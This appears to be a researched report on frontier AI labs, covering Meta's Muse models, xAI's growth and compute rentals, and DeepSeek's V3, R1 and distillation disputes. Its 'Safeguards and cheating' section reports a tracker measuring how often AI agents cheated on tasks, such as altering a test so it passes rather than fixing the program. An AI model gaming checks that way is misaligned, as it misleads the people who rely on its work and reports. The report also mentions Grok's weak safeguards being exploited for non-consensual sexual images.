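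Meta had reasons to reorganise without settling this question. Wang told staff that the four-team structure would let the company reach superintelligence faster. Zuckerberg wanted an assistant for billions of users and for Meta's smart glasses, and these products would need AI over the next ten years even if LeCun was right. FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, and LeCun disliked even the term AGI.

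Meta could afford to act on this because its advertising brought in $46.6 billion in one quarter of 2025. It spent $72.2 billion on capital investment that year, mostly data centres and equipment, and expected to spend $130–145 billion in 2026. Wang recalled that the finance chief, Susan Li, took him aside several times at the end of 2025 to warn that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". FAIR's researchers had worked for years without that kind of pressure over a single result.

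### Muse Spark and Muse Wonder

Meta released the new team's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. The company said it had rebuilt its whole system for making models in nine months, faster than any previous development cycle. It deliberately made the model small and planned to check that each generation worked before training a larger one.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains how the company measured its progress. The team fitted a scaling law to a series of small models trained with the new methods, and estimated that matching Llama 4 Maverick would take less than a tenth of the compute Maverick had used. Meta credited changes to the network's design, the training procedure and the choice of data, but did not say which were new to the field and which its recruits had brought with them.

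Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's model of the same name 52 points on its index, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Maverick scored 18 on the same index. Part of the gain came from a reasoning method that OpenAI had introduced with o1 and that Maverick lacked. Muse Spark did less well on practical multi-step work, trailing GPT-5.4 and even Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and long tasks.

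Fortune (2026) reports that a separate product-focused unit was working alongside Wang's to supply the models with better data. Many observers took this to mean that Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang.

Meta had released two updates by August. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) ranked the second update level with xAI's Grok 4.5 and behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. In September Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, that carries out tasks for users. Witman cites an estimate of 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks.

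Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, in two versions. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company trained both at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. The stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. That was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder* adds that it tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The standard version scored 52. At first, only subscribers to Meta's coding service could use the full version.

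| Release | Meta's best model | Score at release | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 49, corrected to 50 | behind DeepSeek's V3 |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52 | fourth |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | joint second, behind Claude Opus 5.5 |

The scores look like slow, steady progress only because Artificial Analysis keeps making its index harder. On the August 2026 version, Muse Spark scored 43, down from its original 52, and Maverick scored 14. The rankings are a better guide, but they also change quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place 16 days after Muse Wonder came out.

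### What remains of FAIR and of open release

FAIR still exists. In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, and placed them in FAIR, according to an internal memo obtained by Axios and described in Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session*. Their task was to make AI agents safe, which was urgent because Meta was about to release one.

One of the three, the Berkeley professor Dawn Song, became Meta's vice-president of AI research. In TechRadar's *Pour la nouvelle patronne de la recherche en IA chez Meta*, she emphasises trustworthy agents that can do economically valuable work. Building such agents raises plenty of scientific questions, and a leader's priorities don't reveal what every researcher is doing. Still, this focus is very different from that of a laboratory where people could just announce that they wanted to work on speech recognition.

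Meta's policy on open release has changed twice. Muse Spark was its first frontier model without open weights, although the company hoped to open later versions. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller open-weight model trained on Muse Spark's outputs. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scored it at 35, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2 after a revision of the scoring. Glimmer's licence was more open than any Llama licence, with almost no restrictions on commercial use.

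Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model. By November, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed a model called Muse Spark Open, so Meta seems to have kept the promise. But by then Meta's best model was Muse Wonder, which it offered only through its own services.

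Nolan suggests that openness may help Meta stand out from its rivals and win political support. That doesn't make Zuckerberg's argument insincere, but FAIR had a different reason for openness, which was to let other scientists build on its methods. Releasing a finished model that is no longer the company's best is useful to developers, and Meta gives up much less than it would by publishing its methods.

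### What the hiring achieved

Meta went from an embarrassing model to joint second place in 18 months, using money, compute and people who had already built frontier models elsewhere. Hiring is one of the main ways that methods spread between laboratories, and Meta's recruits knew before they arrived which approaches worked. Meta's success therefore shows that a rich company can catch up by using known methods, but it isn't evidence that the same team could have discovered reasoning models in 2023, when few people outside OpenAI believed in them.

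It is also hard to argue that Meta had to shrink FAIR to catch up. Even if each of the 600 lost jobs had cost $1 million a year, the saving would be less than 0.5 per cent of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Researchers also use compute and managers' attention, which were scarcer than money. But Meta hired the new team and expanded its data centres while making the cuts, so nobody can tell from the results whether the cuts helped.

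Some former employees thought a company like Meta should not have had such a laboratory. Erik Meijer, whose research team Meta laid off in 2022, told Goldman that companies wanting fundamental research should fund universities unconditionally and have their own researchers work closely with product teams. Meta's recovery gives this view some support, since the company was able to buy knowledge it had failed to develop itself.

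Meta's earlier recovery suggests that the academic-style laboratory was useful. When ChatGPT took Meta by surprise in 2022, the company already employed people who could build a competitive language model, because FAIR had let them work on the subject before any product needed it. In 2025, with most of those people gone, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in another company and offered researchers some of the largest pay packages in the industry. The costs of the two efforts are not directly comparable, because the stake has value of its own and Meta had a harder goal the second time. Still, FAIR had been a cheap way to prepare for advances Meta did not foresee, and the company let much of that capacity go.

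Another former FAIR researcher told Goldman in April 2025 that the industry alternates between exploiting existing methods and exploring new ones. He said it was then in a period of exploitation but would soon return to exploration, which is why companies keep exploratory research teams. Meta cut its team six months later. If he is right, the cut will harm Meta only when the field next changes methods. LeCun estimates that world models alone could take until the mid-2030s.

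## xAI: entering late with capital and computing power

When ChatGPT came out, Meta had been doing AI research for nine years and Elon Musk's xAI did not yet exist. Musk founded it in March 2023 with eleven others, several of them from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. By then the basic method for building a large language model was widely known, and xAI set out to apply it with more compute than its rivals. xAI is the clearest test among the seven cases of whether a newcomer can catch up that way.

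xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, which sounds research-led, but its plan was mostly about construction. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026 and explained the thinking to investors in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It argued that the main limits on AI are chips, data centres and electricity, and that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack".

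### Colossus and the first Grok models

In 2024 xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, inside a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. According to SpaceX, the first group of chips was running within 122 days, and the first group at a second site, Colossus II, within 91. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison favours xAI, because it sets the first part of a project in an existing building against a whole data centre built on empty land. Still, capacity grew extremely fast, from 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 gigawatts a year later, according to SiliconANGLE.

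xAI announced funding rounds of $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. It needed the money. In 2025 Musk's AI business, which by then included the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion.

xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. In July 2025, when the company was little more than two years old, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first on its index, with 73 points against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. SpaceX claimed to investors that Grok had reached the frontier on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, faster than other leading developers had reported doing. A late starter has an advantage on this measure, because xAI could build on what OpenAI and Google had already found to work and hire some of the people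 who had produced those results.

Known methods and a lot of compute were therefore enough for xAI to catch up with the leading developers, but keeping up with them was harder. In March 2026, Musk replied to a post on X that put xAI seven months behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### The takeover and the loss of the founders

SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026. Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026) gives the price as $250 billion, all in shares. Less than a year earlier, xAI's merger with X had valued the two companies at a combined $113 billion, according to Observer (2026).

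The deal made SpaceX the parent company of xAI, as Google is of DeepMind, but SpaceX is much less wealthy than Google. Its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, which would not have covered xAI's operating loss, let alone its spending on data centres. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 and expected to raise about $74 billion.

xAI's founders had begun to leave before the merger. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in April 2024, and Igor Babuschkin, a leading engineer on Grok, left in July 2025 to start an investment firm. Days after the merger, Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who led safety, resigned within a day of each other. By then, half of the twelve founders had left. Musk responded that a fast-growing company's structure "must evolve just like any living organism".

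Two more co-founders, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang, left after Musk reportedly complained that xAI's coding tools were worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In mid-March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. The Indian Express reports that staff from SpaceX and Tesla had come in to assess xAI's employees and dismiss weak performers. Musk's team also reviewed rejected job applications to look for people it should have interviewed. Only two co-founders besides Musk remained then, and both had left by the end of the month.

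The eleven did not all leave for the same reason. Greg Yang had Lyme disease, and Christian Szegedy said he was on good terms with the team and thought it had a bright future. Many employees who were not founders left too. Infobae reports that by May, more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the merger, including leaders of Grok's coding and voice work. At least 11 of them went to Meta and at least seven to Thinking Machines Lab, a neolab.

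### Catching up in coding

xAI first hired two product leaders from the coding start-up Cursor. In April SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with compute, and obtained an option to buy it for $60 billion in shares. Walking away would have cost up to $10 billion in fees. SpaceX completed the purchase in August, paying more than four times what Meta had paid for its stake in Scale AI.

SpaceX gave investors a reasonable technical case for the deal. Cursor has records of how programmers phrase requests and correct the results, which SpaceX expected would help train Grok. But Anthropic had seen the value of code by 2023, and SpaceX was paying a high price partly because it had come to code late.

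Grok 4.5 followed in July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August. The company, which had just renamed itself SpaceXAI, used standard methods to make Grok 4.6. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), engineers trained it for longer, partly on AI-generated data meant to improve its reasoning. They then trained it to imitate sample answers, with help from Grok 4.5, and finished with reinforcement learning.

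The company reported that Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In March, Musk had promised to catch up within the year, and then to pull so far ahead that people would need a space telescope to see who was second. By this measure, xAI had nearly caught up five months later.

Within another ten weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released new leading models. xAI released Grok 4.7, but Mike Nicolls, president of SpaceX's AI division, told staff in November that they were falling behind Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) attributes this to The New York Times.

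That month the division cut most of the team behind Grok Imagine, which makes images and video. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* put the number at about 60 people. A small group stayed to maintain the product, while the company prioritised coding and Grok Bot, an agent that carries out tasks. In March Musk had said he was doubling down on Imagine and that its next version would be "epic".

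The reversal is one of the clearest examples of an opportunistic strategy among the seven cases. It may also have been the right decision, because video takes far more compute than text, Imagine reportedly trailed its best competitors, and OpenAI had cut Sora for similar reasons.

### Safeguards and cheating

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that are relevant to whether a company in a hurry neglects its models' behaviour. Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated on their tasks, for instance by altering a test instead of fixing the program that fails it.

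| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 did very badly on cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse, even though Google owns the oldest research laboratory of the seven. The gap between Google's two models is larger than the gap between Grok and OpenAI's model. Since cheating can vary so greatly within one company, a single result for xAI is weak evidence about the effect of its strategy. The figures are still a good reason to be careful about giving Grok 4.7 unsupervised work.

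A surge of new Grok users in early 2026 is better evidence of how xAI weighed growth against caution. The Indian Express attributes the surge mainly to the company's lax safeguards. People were using the chatbot to make sexual images of others without their consent, including images of children, and regulators in several countries objected.

### Renting the chips to rivals

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic took all of the original Colossus, with more than 220,000 chips, and later part of Colossus II. Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). Google signed a similar contract in June, and the start-up Reflection AI is also a customer.

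News reports give different sums for these contracts, partly because the terms changed. In its June filing, SpaceX reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips. After further agreements, Anthropic reported in its own filing that the fee would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The total could be up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027.

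The New York Times reported that Google would pay SpaceX about $800 million a month. *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) cites SpaceX's filing, which puts the payments at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Google can pay less if SpaceX delivers less, which might explain the difference. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026) quotes the same filing as promising about 110,000 chips. That makes Google's price per chip more than twice Anthropic's original price, though the chips may not be of the same generation.

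The rentals greatly changed the AI division's results. The figures for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 come from The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump* and Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. Those for the first half of 2026 come from SpaceX's June filing and SiliconANGLE.

| Quarter | AI revenue, $ billion | Operating profit or loss, $ billion | Capacity, gigawatts |
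|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 0.8 | −1.7 | 0.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 0.8 | −2.5 | about 1.0 |
| April–June 2026 | 2.6 | −1.3 | 1.4 |
| July–September 2026 | 7.6 | +0.4 | 1.7 |

Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, overstates SpaceX's income from renting out computing power by putting it at more than half of the total. The whole AI division, which includes X, Grok and Cursor, brought in 52 per cent of third-quarter revenue. SpaceX attributed $6.7 billion of the year's growth to AI products and infrastructure together. Even if all of that came from rentals, they would make up 46 per cent of revenue.

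SpaceX's quarterly filing provides a lower limit. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5 per cent of revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg's source identified the customer as Anthropic. This is more credible because Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on a similar amount, about $5 billion, of compute rented at short notice. Another customer provided 16.6 per cent of revenue, but the filing does not show that it was Google, whose full monthly fee began only in October.

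### Why xAI fell behind

Vahid Kazemi, who worked on Grok's audio models, complained on leaving that all AI laboratories were "building the exact same thing, and it's boring". xAI has produced nothing as influential as the Transformer or o1. But a lack of original research does not explain why xAI did worse in 2026 than in 2025, because it relied just as much on known methods in 2025 and still reached first place. Meta also climbed to joint second with methods that its recruits had largely learned elsewhere. Original research might have given xAI a lasting lead, but it wasn't necessary for keeping up.

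The evidence of poor management is stronger. IBTimes UK, citing The New York Times, reports that xAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. Some of the spare capacity may have been meant for customers who never came. Even so, xAI had more compute than it could use, despite believing that compute would decide the race. Musk's statement about how xAI was built also suggests poor management, and it is partly a criticism of himself, since he had run the company from the start.

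The departures are harder to interpret. Losing the heads of several teams must have slowed the work, but researchers also leave a laboratory because it has fallen behind, or because a merger has made their shares valuable.

xAI was late to coding, as Google was. Google drew level within about six months of admitting the problem, despite losing famous researchers of its own. Eight months after Musk's admission, Nicolls still thought xAI was losing ground. Late entry explains what xAI had to catch up on, but a better-run laboratory might have done it sooner.

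Musk's response has been largely commercial. In August he renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). He told them that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores and that they could be dismissed for wasting chips. He was more cheerful in public, saying at a conference in November that Anthropic was very likely to keep renting and wanted far more capacity. When a rumour spread that Anthropic would leave in mid-2027, he said SpaceX would be willing to take the chips back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

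He has a good case for renting out chips that would otherwise sit idle. If a laboratory has 100 chips and can use only 45, renting out the other 55 doesn't hold back its research. SpaceX also told investors that it had enough capacity left for its own models and could take rented chips back if it needed them.

The profits are less secure than the quarterly results suggest. CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that AI took $16.4 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, more than twice the division's revenue. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) describes short-term rentals as very attractive while compute is scarce, but estimates that each new gigawatt costs $30–50 billion. SpaceX therefore needs to rent out the chips for years to recover their cost, but customers can cancel their contracts in months. Anthropic's contracts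 with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly impossible to cancel, so if it needed less compute, it would probably drop SpaceX first.

Renting out chips also makes research more expensive for xAI, because each experiment uses chips that outside customers would pay for. Musk has asked engineers to justify their use of compute. An engineer improving Grok's coding can point to likely sales, but someone testing an unfamiliar kind of network usually can't. The rule probably reduces waste, but a similar rule at OpenAI would have made it difficult to defend o1 in 2023, when many people there saw no need for it.

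## DeepSeek: research paid for by a hedge fund

Unlike Musk's engineers, researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek could use its training chips at any time without approval, according to Liang Wenfeng, who founded it in 2023. DeepSeek had no outside investors because its money and chips came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang had also founded.

### High-Flyer's money and chips

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning it trades using mathematical models and computer programs. By 2021, six years after its founding, it managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* by the journalist 于 (2023). Around then it spent about 1 billion yuan on a computing cluster with some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

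Liang said that investing alone would have needed only a few chips. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that he began buying AI chips as a side project before the United States restricted their export to China. A business partner recalled that Liang could not explain the plan beyond saying it would be a "game change".

High-Flyer also had a business reason to look beyond finance. In another article, Fortune (2025) reports losses after Chinese regulators cracked down on quantitative traders, and presents the fund's move into AGI research as partly a response to the government's priorities. But High-Flyer built the cluster two years before it announced that move, so regulatory pressure is probably not the whole explanation.

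High-Flyer still managed a reported $8 billion in early 2025. Most of the money in a hedge fund usually belongs to its clients, so the firm can pay for research only from its fees, its share of the gains and its own capital. A 2 per cent annual fee, for example, would bring in $160 million a year. That would be plenty for a research group, but OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions.

### Liang's account of his aims

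By early 2025 Liang had given only two media interviews about his work, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. The interviews are good evidence of what he intended, but he was also trying to recruit researchers at the time, which may have influenced what he said.

In the 2023 interview, he told Yu that he was motivated by curiosity and wanted to test whether human thought is essentially a language process, in which case AGI might emerge from language models. He said he probably could not find a commercial reason for the work, because basic research earns a poor return. Copying an existing model takes only a few training runs, whereas research requires many experiments. He had approached venture capitalists, but they wanted products quickly and a way to sell their stakes.

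ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the second interview, from July 2024. Liang said that DeepSeek aimed to reach the technical frontier rather than make a quick profit. He hired for passion and curiosity, mostly choosing recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. Researchers proposed their own projects, and managers put more resources behind the promising ones. One young researcher's personal interest led to a new design for part of the Transformer, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

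DeepSeek's strategy is close to the research-led end of the scale, though Liang also paid attention to what was already working. He began hiring in late 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and planned to replicate GPT-4 while studying it. DeepSeek also sold access to its models at a small profit, and in May 2024 its low prices set off a price war among Chinese AI companies.

### V3: making a known design cheaper

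DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways to get more out of a limited number of chips.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of smaller networks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each piece. DeepSeek cites earlier work on the idea, from 2017, by Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors.

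Mixture-of-experts models tend to send too much text to a few experts, while the chips holding the others sit idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on adjusting the experts' selection scores after each training step, slightly lowering those of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones. This changed which experts the model chose, but not how much weight it gave to their results.

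Another method, multi-head latent attention, grew out of the young researcher's idea. As a Transformer generates text, it stores numbers describing all the earlier text, and in a long conversation these take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's version compresses them into a much shorter list and works from that. According to ChinaTalk's translation, it needs 5–13 per cent of the usual memory.

DeepSeek also did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit ones. This saves time and memory but increases rounding errors, so the engineers kept greater precision for the most sensitive calculations. They arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while calculating.

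DeepSeek still used the Transformer, but its willingness to alter the model's design set it apart from most Chinese companies, which Liang's interviewer observed were copying the design of Meta's Llama.

### R1: learning from answers a computer can check

DeepSeek's best-known research result, R1, came a month later. It is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues explain how they trained it, starting with an experimental version called R1-Zero.

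DeepSeek's researchers gave the V3 base model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, giving its reasoning and then an answer. A program checked each answer against the known solution or, for code, ran it on a set of tests. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns one point. The procedure subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. Comparing attempts with one another also removes the need for a second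 large network to estimate the model's expected score.

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning, but during training the model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the researchers first trained the base model on thousands of examples that were easier to read. They then used more reinforcement learning and about 800,000 further examples, which also covered tasks such as writing. The method works best where a computer can check the answer. When DeepSeek used another model to score helpfulness, R1's scores could rise while its programming got worse.

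### What the published costs leave out

DeepSeek calculated its training costs by assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

These figures cover only the final training runs. DeepSeek states that V3's figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and R1's excludes trials on a smaller model. Neither includes salaries or the purchase of a cluster. High-Flyer's 10,000-chip cluster cost roughly 25 times as much as V3's training run, and DeepSeek trained V3 on different chips. The chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 newer chips, according to ChinaTalk.

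The total is therefore closer to the cost of repeating the work than to the cost of discovering how to do it. The right comparison is with the cost of a rival's final training run, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at tens of millions of dollars, and DeepSeek was still remarkably cheap by that measure.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek (2026) lists an early version of R1 on 20 November, about ten weeks later, and R1 itself on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1. On the AIME, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and the December version of o1 scored 79.2. OpenAI's model scored higher on graduate-level science questions (75.7 to 71.5) and much higher on a test of factual knowledge.

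Both companies started work well before those releases. OpenAI had committed to reasoning models by late 2023. DeepSeek introduced the group-comparison method in a paper on mathematics in early 2024. In July, two months before o1 came out, Liang told Waves that mathematics and code were natural testing grounds for AGI because, as in Go, a system could teach itself and check the results.

DeepSeek was therefore already heading in this direction, but o1 showed that training a model to reason at length worked on a large scale, which had been the most expensive thing to test. OpenAI's staff had needed a lot of persuading that it would. After September 2024, DeepSeek's researchers knew that the result was possible and roughly how good it could be.

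R1 is best described as a largely independent method for achieving a result that OpenAI had reached first. The method was valuable in itself because OpenAI had kept its own secret. DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version, appeared in Nature that September. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

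### The dispute over rivals' outputs

DeepSeek's critics attribute its speed to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do it with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from using theirs this way. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data improperly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*.

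DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged in the R1 paper that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them deliberately. Sun found the rebuttal as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that this was true, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's method did not need OpenAI's examples.

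OpenAI made more specific accusations in a February 2026 memo to Congress. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised their location to get around its restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Seetharaman and Arámburo report in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

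Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* puts DeepSeek's share at just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent. That is small compared with the others' totals but could still be useful, since R1's training used about 600,000 reasoning examples.

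The US government has taken the companies' side. AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) reports that the US cyber defence agency called distillation the core of these laboratories' strategy and said they had used it since at least late 2024. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models.

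OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from restrictions on a cheaper competitor, but they can also see their own access records. DeepSeek has not answered the later accusations in comparable detail. Its defence of R1 is fairly strong because other researchers have tested the method, but that defence does not cover its newer models. Distillation might have saved DeepSeek time and money on those models, but it would not explain V3's load balancing or compressed memory.

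### V4 and the limits of cheap research

After R1, DeepSeek released only modest updates for more than a year, while its Chinese rivals released new models quickly. A preview of V4 appeared on 24 April 2026 after repeated delays (Qu, *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*). The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and can take in about 750,000 words at once. In the test results in Mint's *DeepSeek is back*, it narrowly beat GPT-5.4 at competitive programming but trailed it on work with software tools. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 hours before the V4 preview.

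DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, according to Investor.bg's *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg report. DeepSeek also said a shortage of compute severely limited how many V4-Pro users it could serve. It hoped to cut prices once new Huawei chips became available later in the year. Liang had said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. V4 can run on Huawei's chips, which reduces DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia but does not remove the shortage.

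DeepSeek is no longer clearly the leading Chinese laboratory. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how Kimi K3, from DeepSeek's rival Moonshot, dominated the American policy debate that summer. Moonshot was also the only Chinese company that Artificial Analysis ranked above Meta in August.

DeepSeek has released models faster since then. It released the official version of V4-Pro, with better agent abilities, on 13 August (Reuters, *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion*, 2026). Two versions of the smaller V4.1-Flash followed in September and October. In November DeepSeek began selling developers the components of its own app, such as web search and speech recognition. Liang had said in 2024 that DeepSeek could work on applications if it needed to, but that research would come first.

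DeepSeek has continued to publish model weights, and it seems to have kept R1's main inventors for some time. A revised version of the R1 paper marks five authors as having left, none of them among its 18 core contributors, but some of the company's core researchers may have left since then.

### Outside money on Liang's terms

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion from investors, who valued it at over $50 billion. Liang, who had owned nearly 90 per cent of the company, put in about $3 billion himself, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most other investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. A state-backed AI fund was the exception, investing about $150 million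 directly and keeping its voting rights.

The funding round was less of a reversal of strategy than Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* suggests, because Liang had sought outside funders in 2023 but disliked what they wanted in return. By 2026 he could set the terms. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that he repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing AGI. But some investors have pressed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, and it is expanding the teams that build agents, which could bring in revenue.

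The money is meant for research and more compute. A hedge fund's income could support DeepSeek while a final training run cost about $6 million and the laboratory already had its chips, but not easily once it needed new data centres and had competitors worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The new sum is still modest compared with the $65 billion Anthropic had raised the month before.

### Whether it takes an owner who will forgo returns

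Liang's patience clearly helped, but he has postponed his returns more than given them up. His stake was worth tens of billions of dollars on paper by June 2026. Indifference to profit is also not enough by itself, as OpenAI found when donations could not cover its costs.

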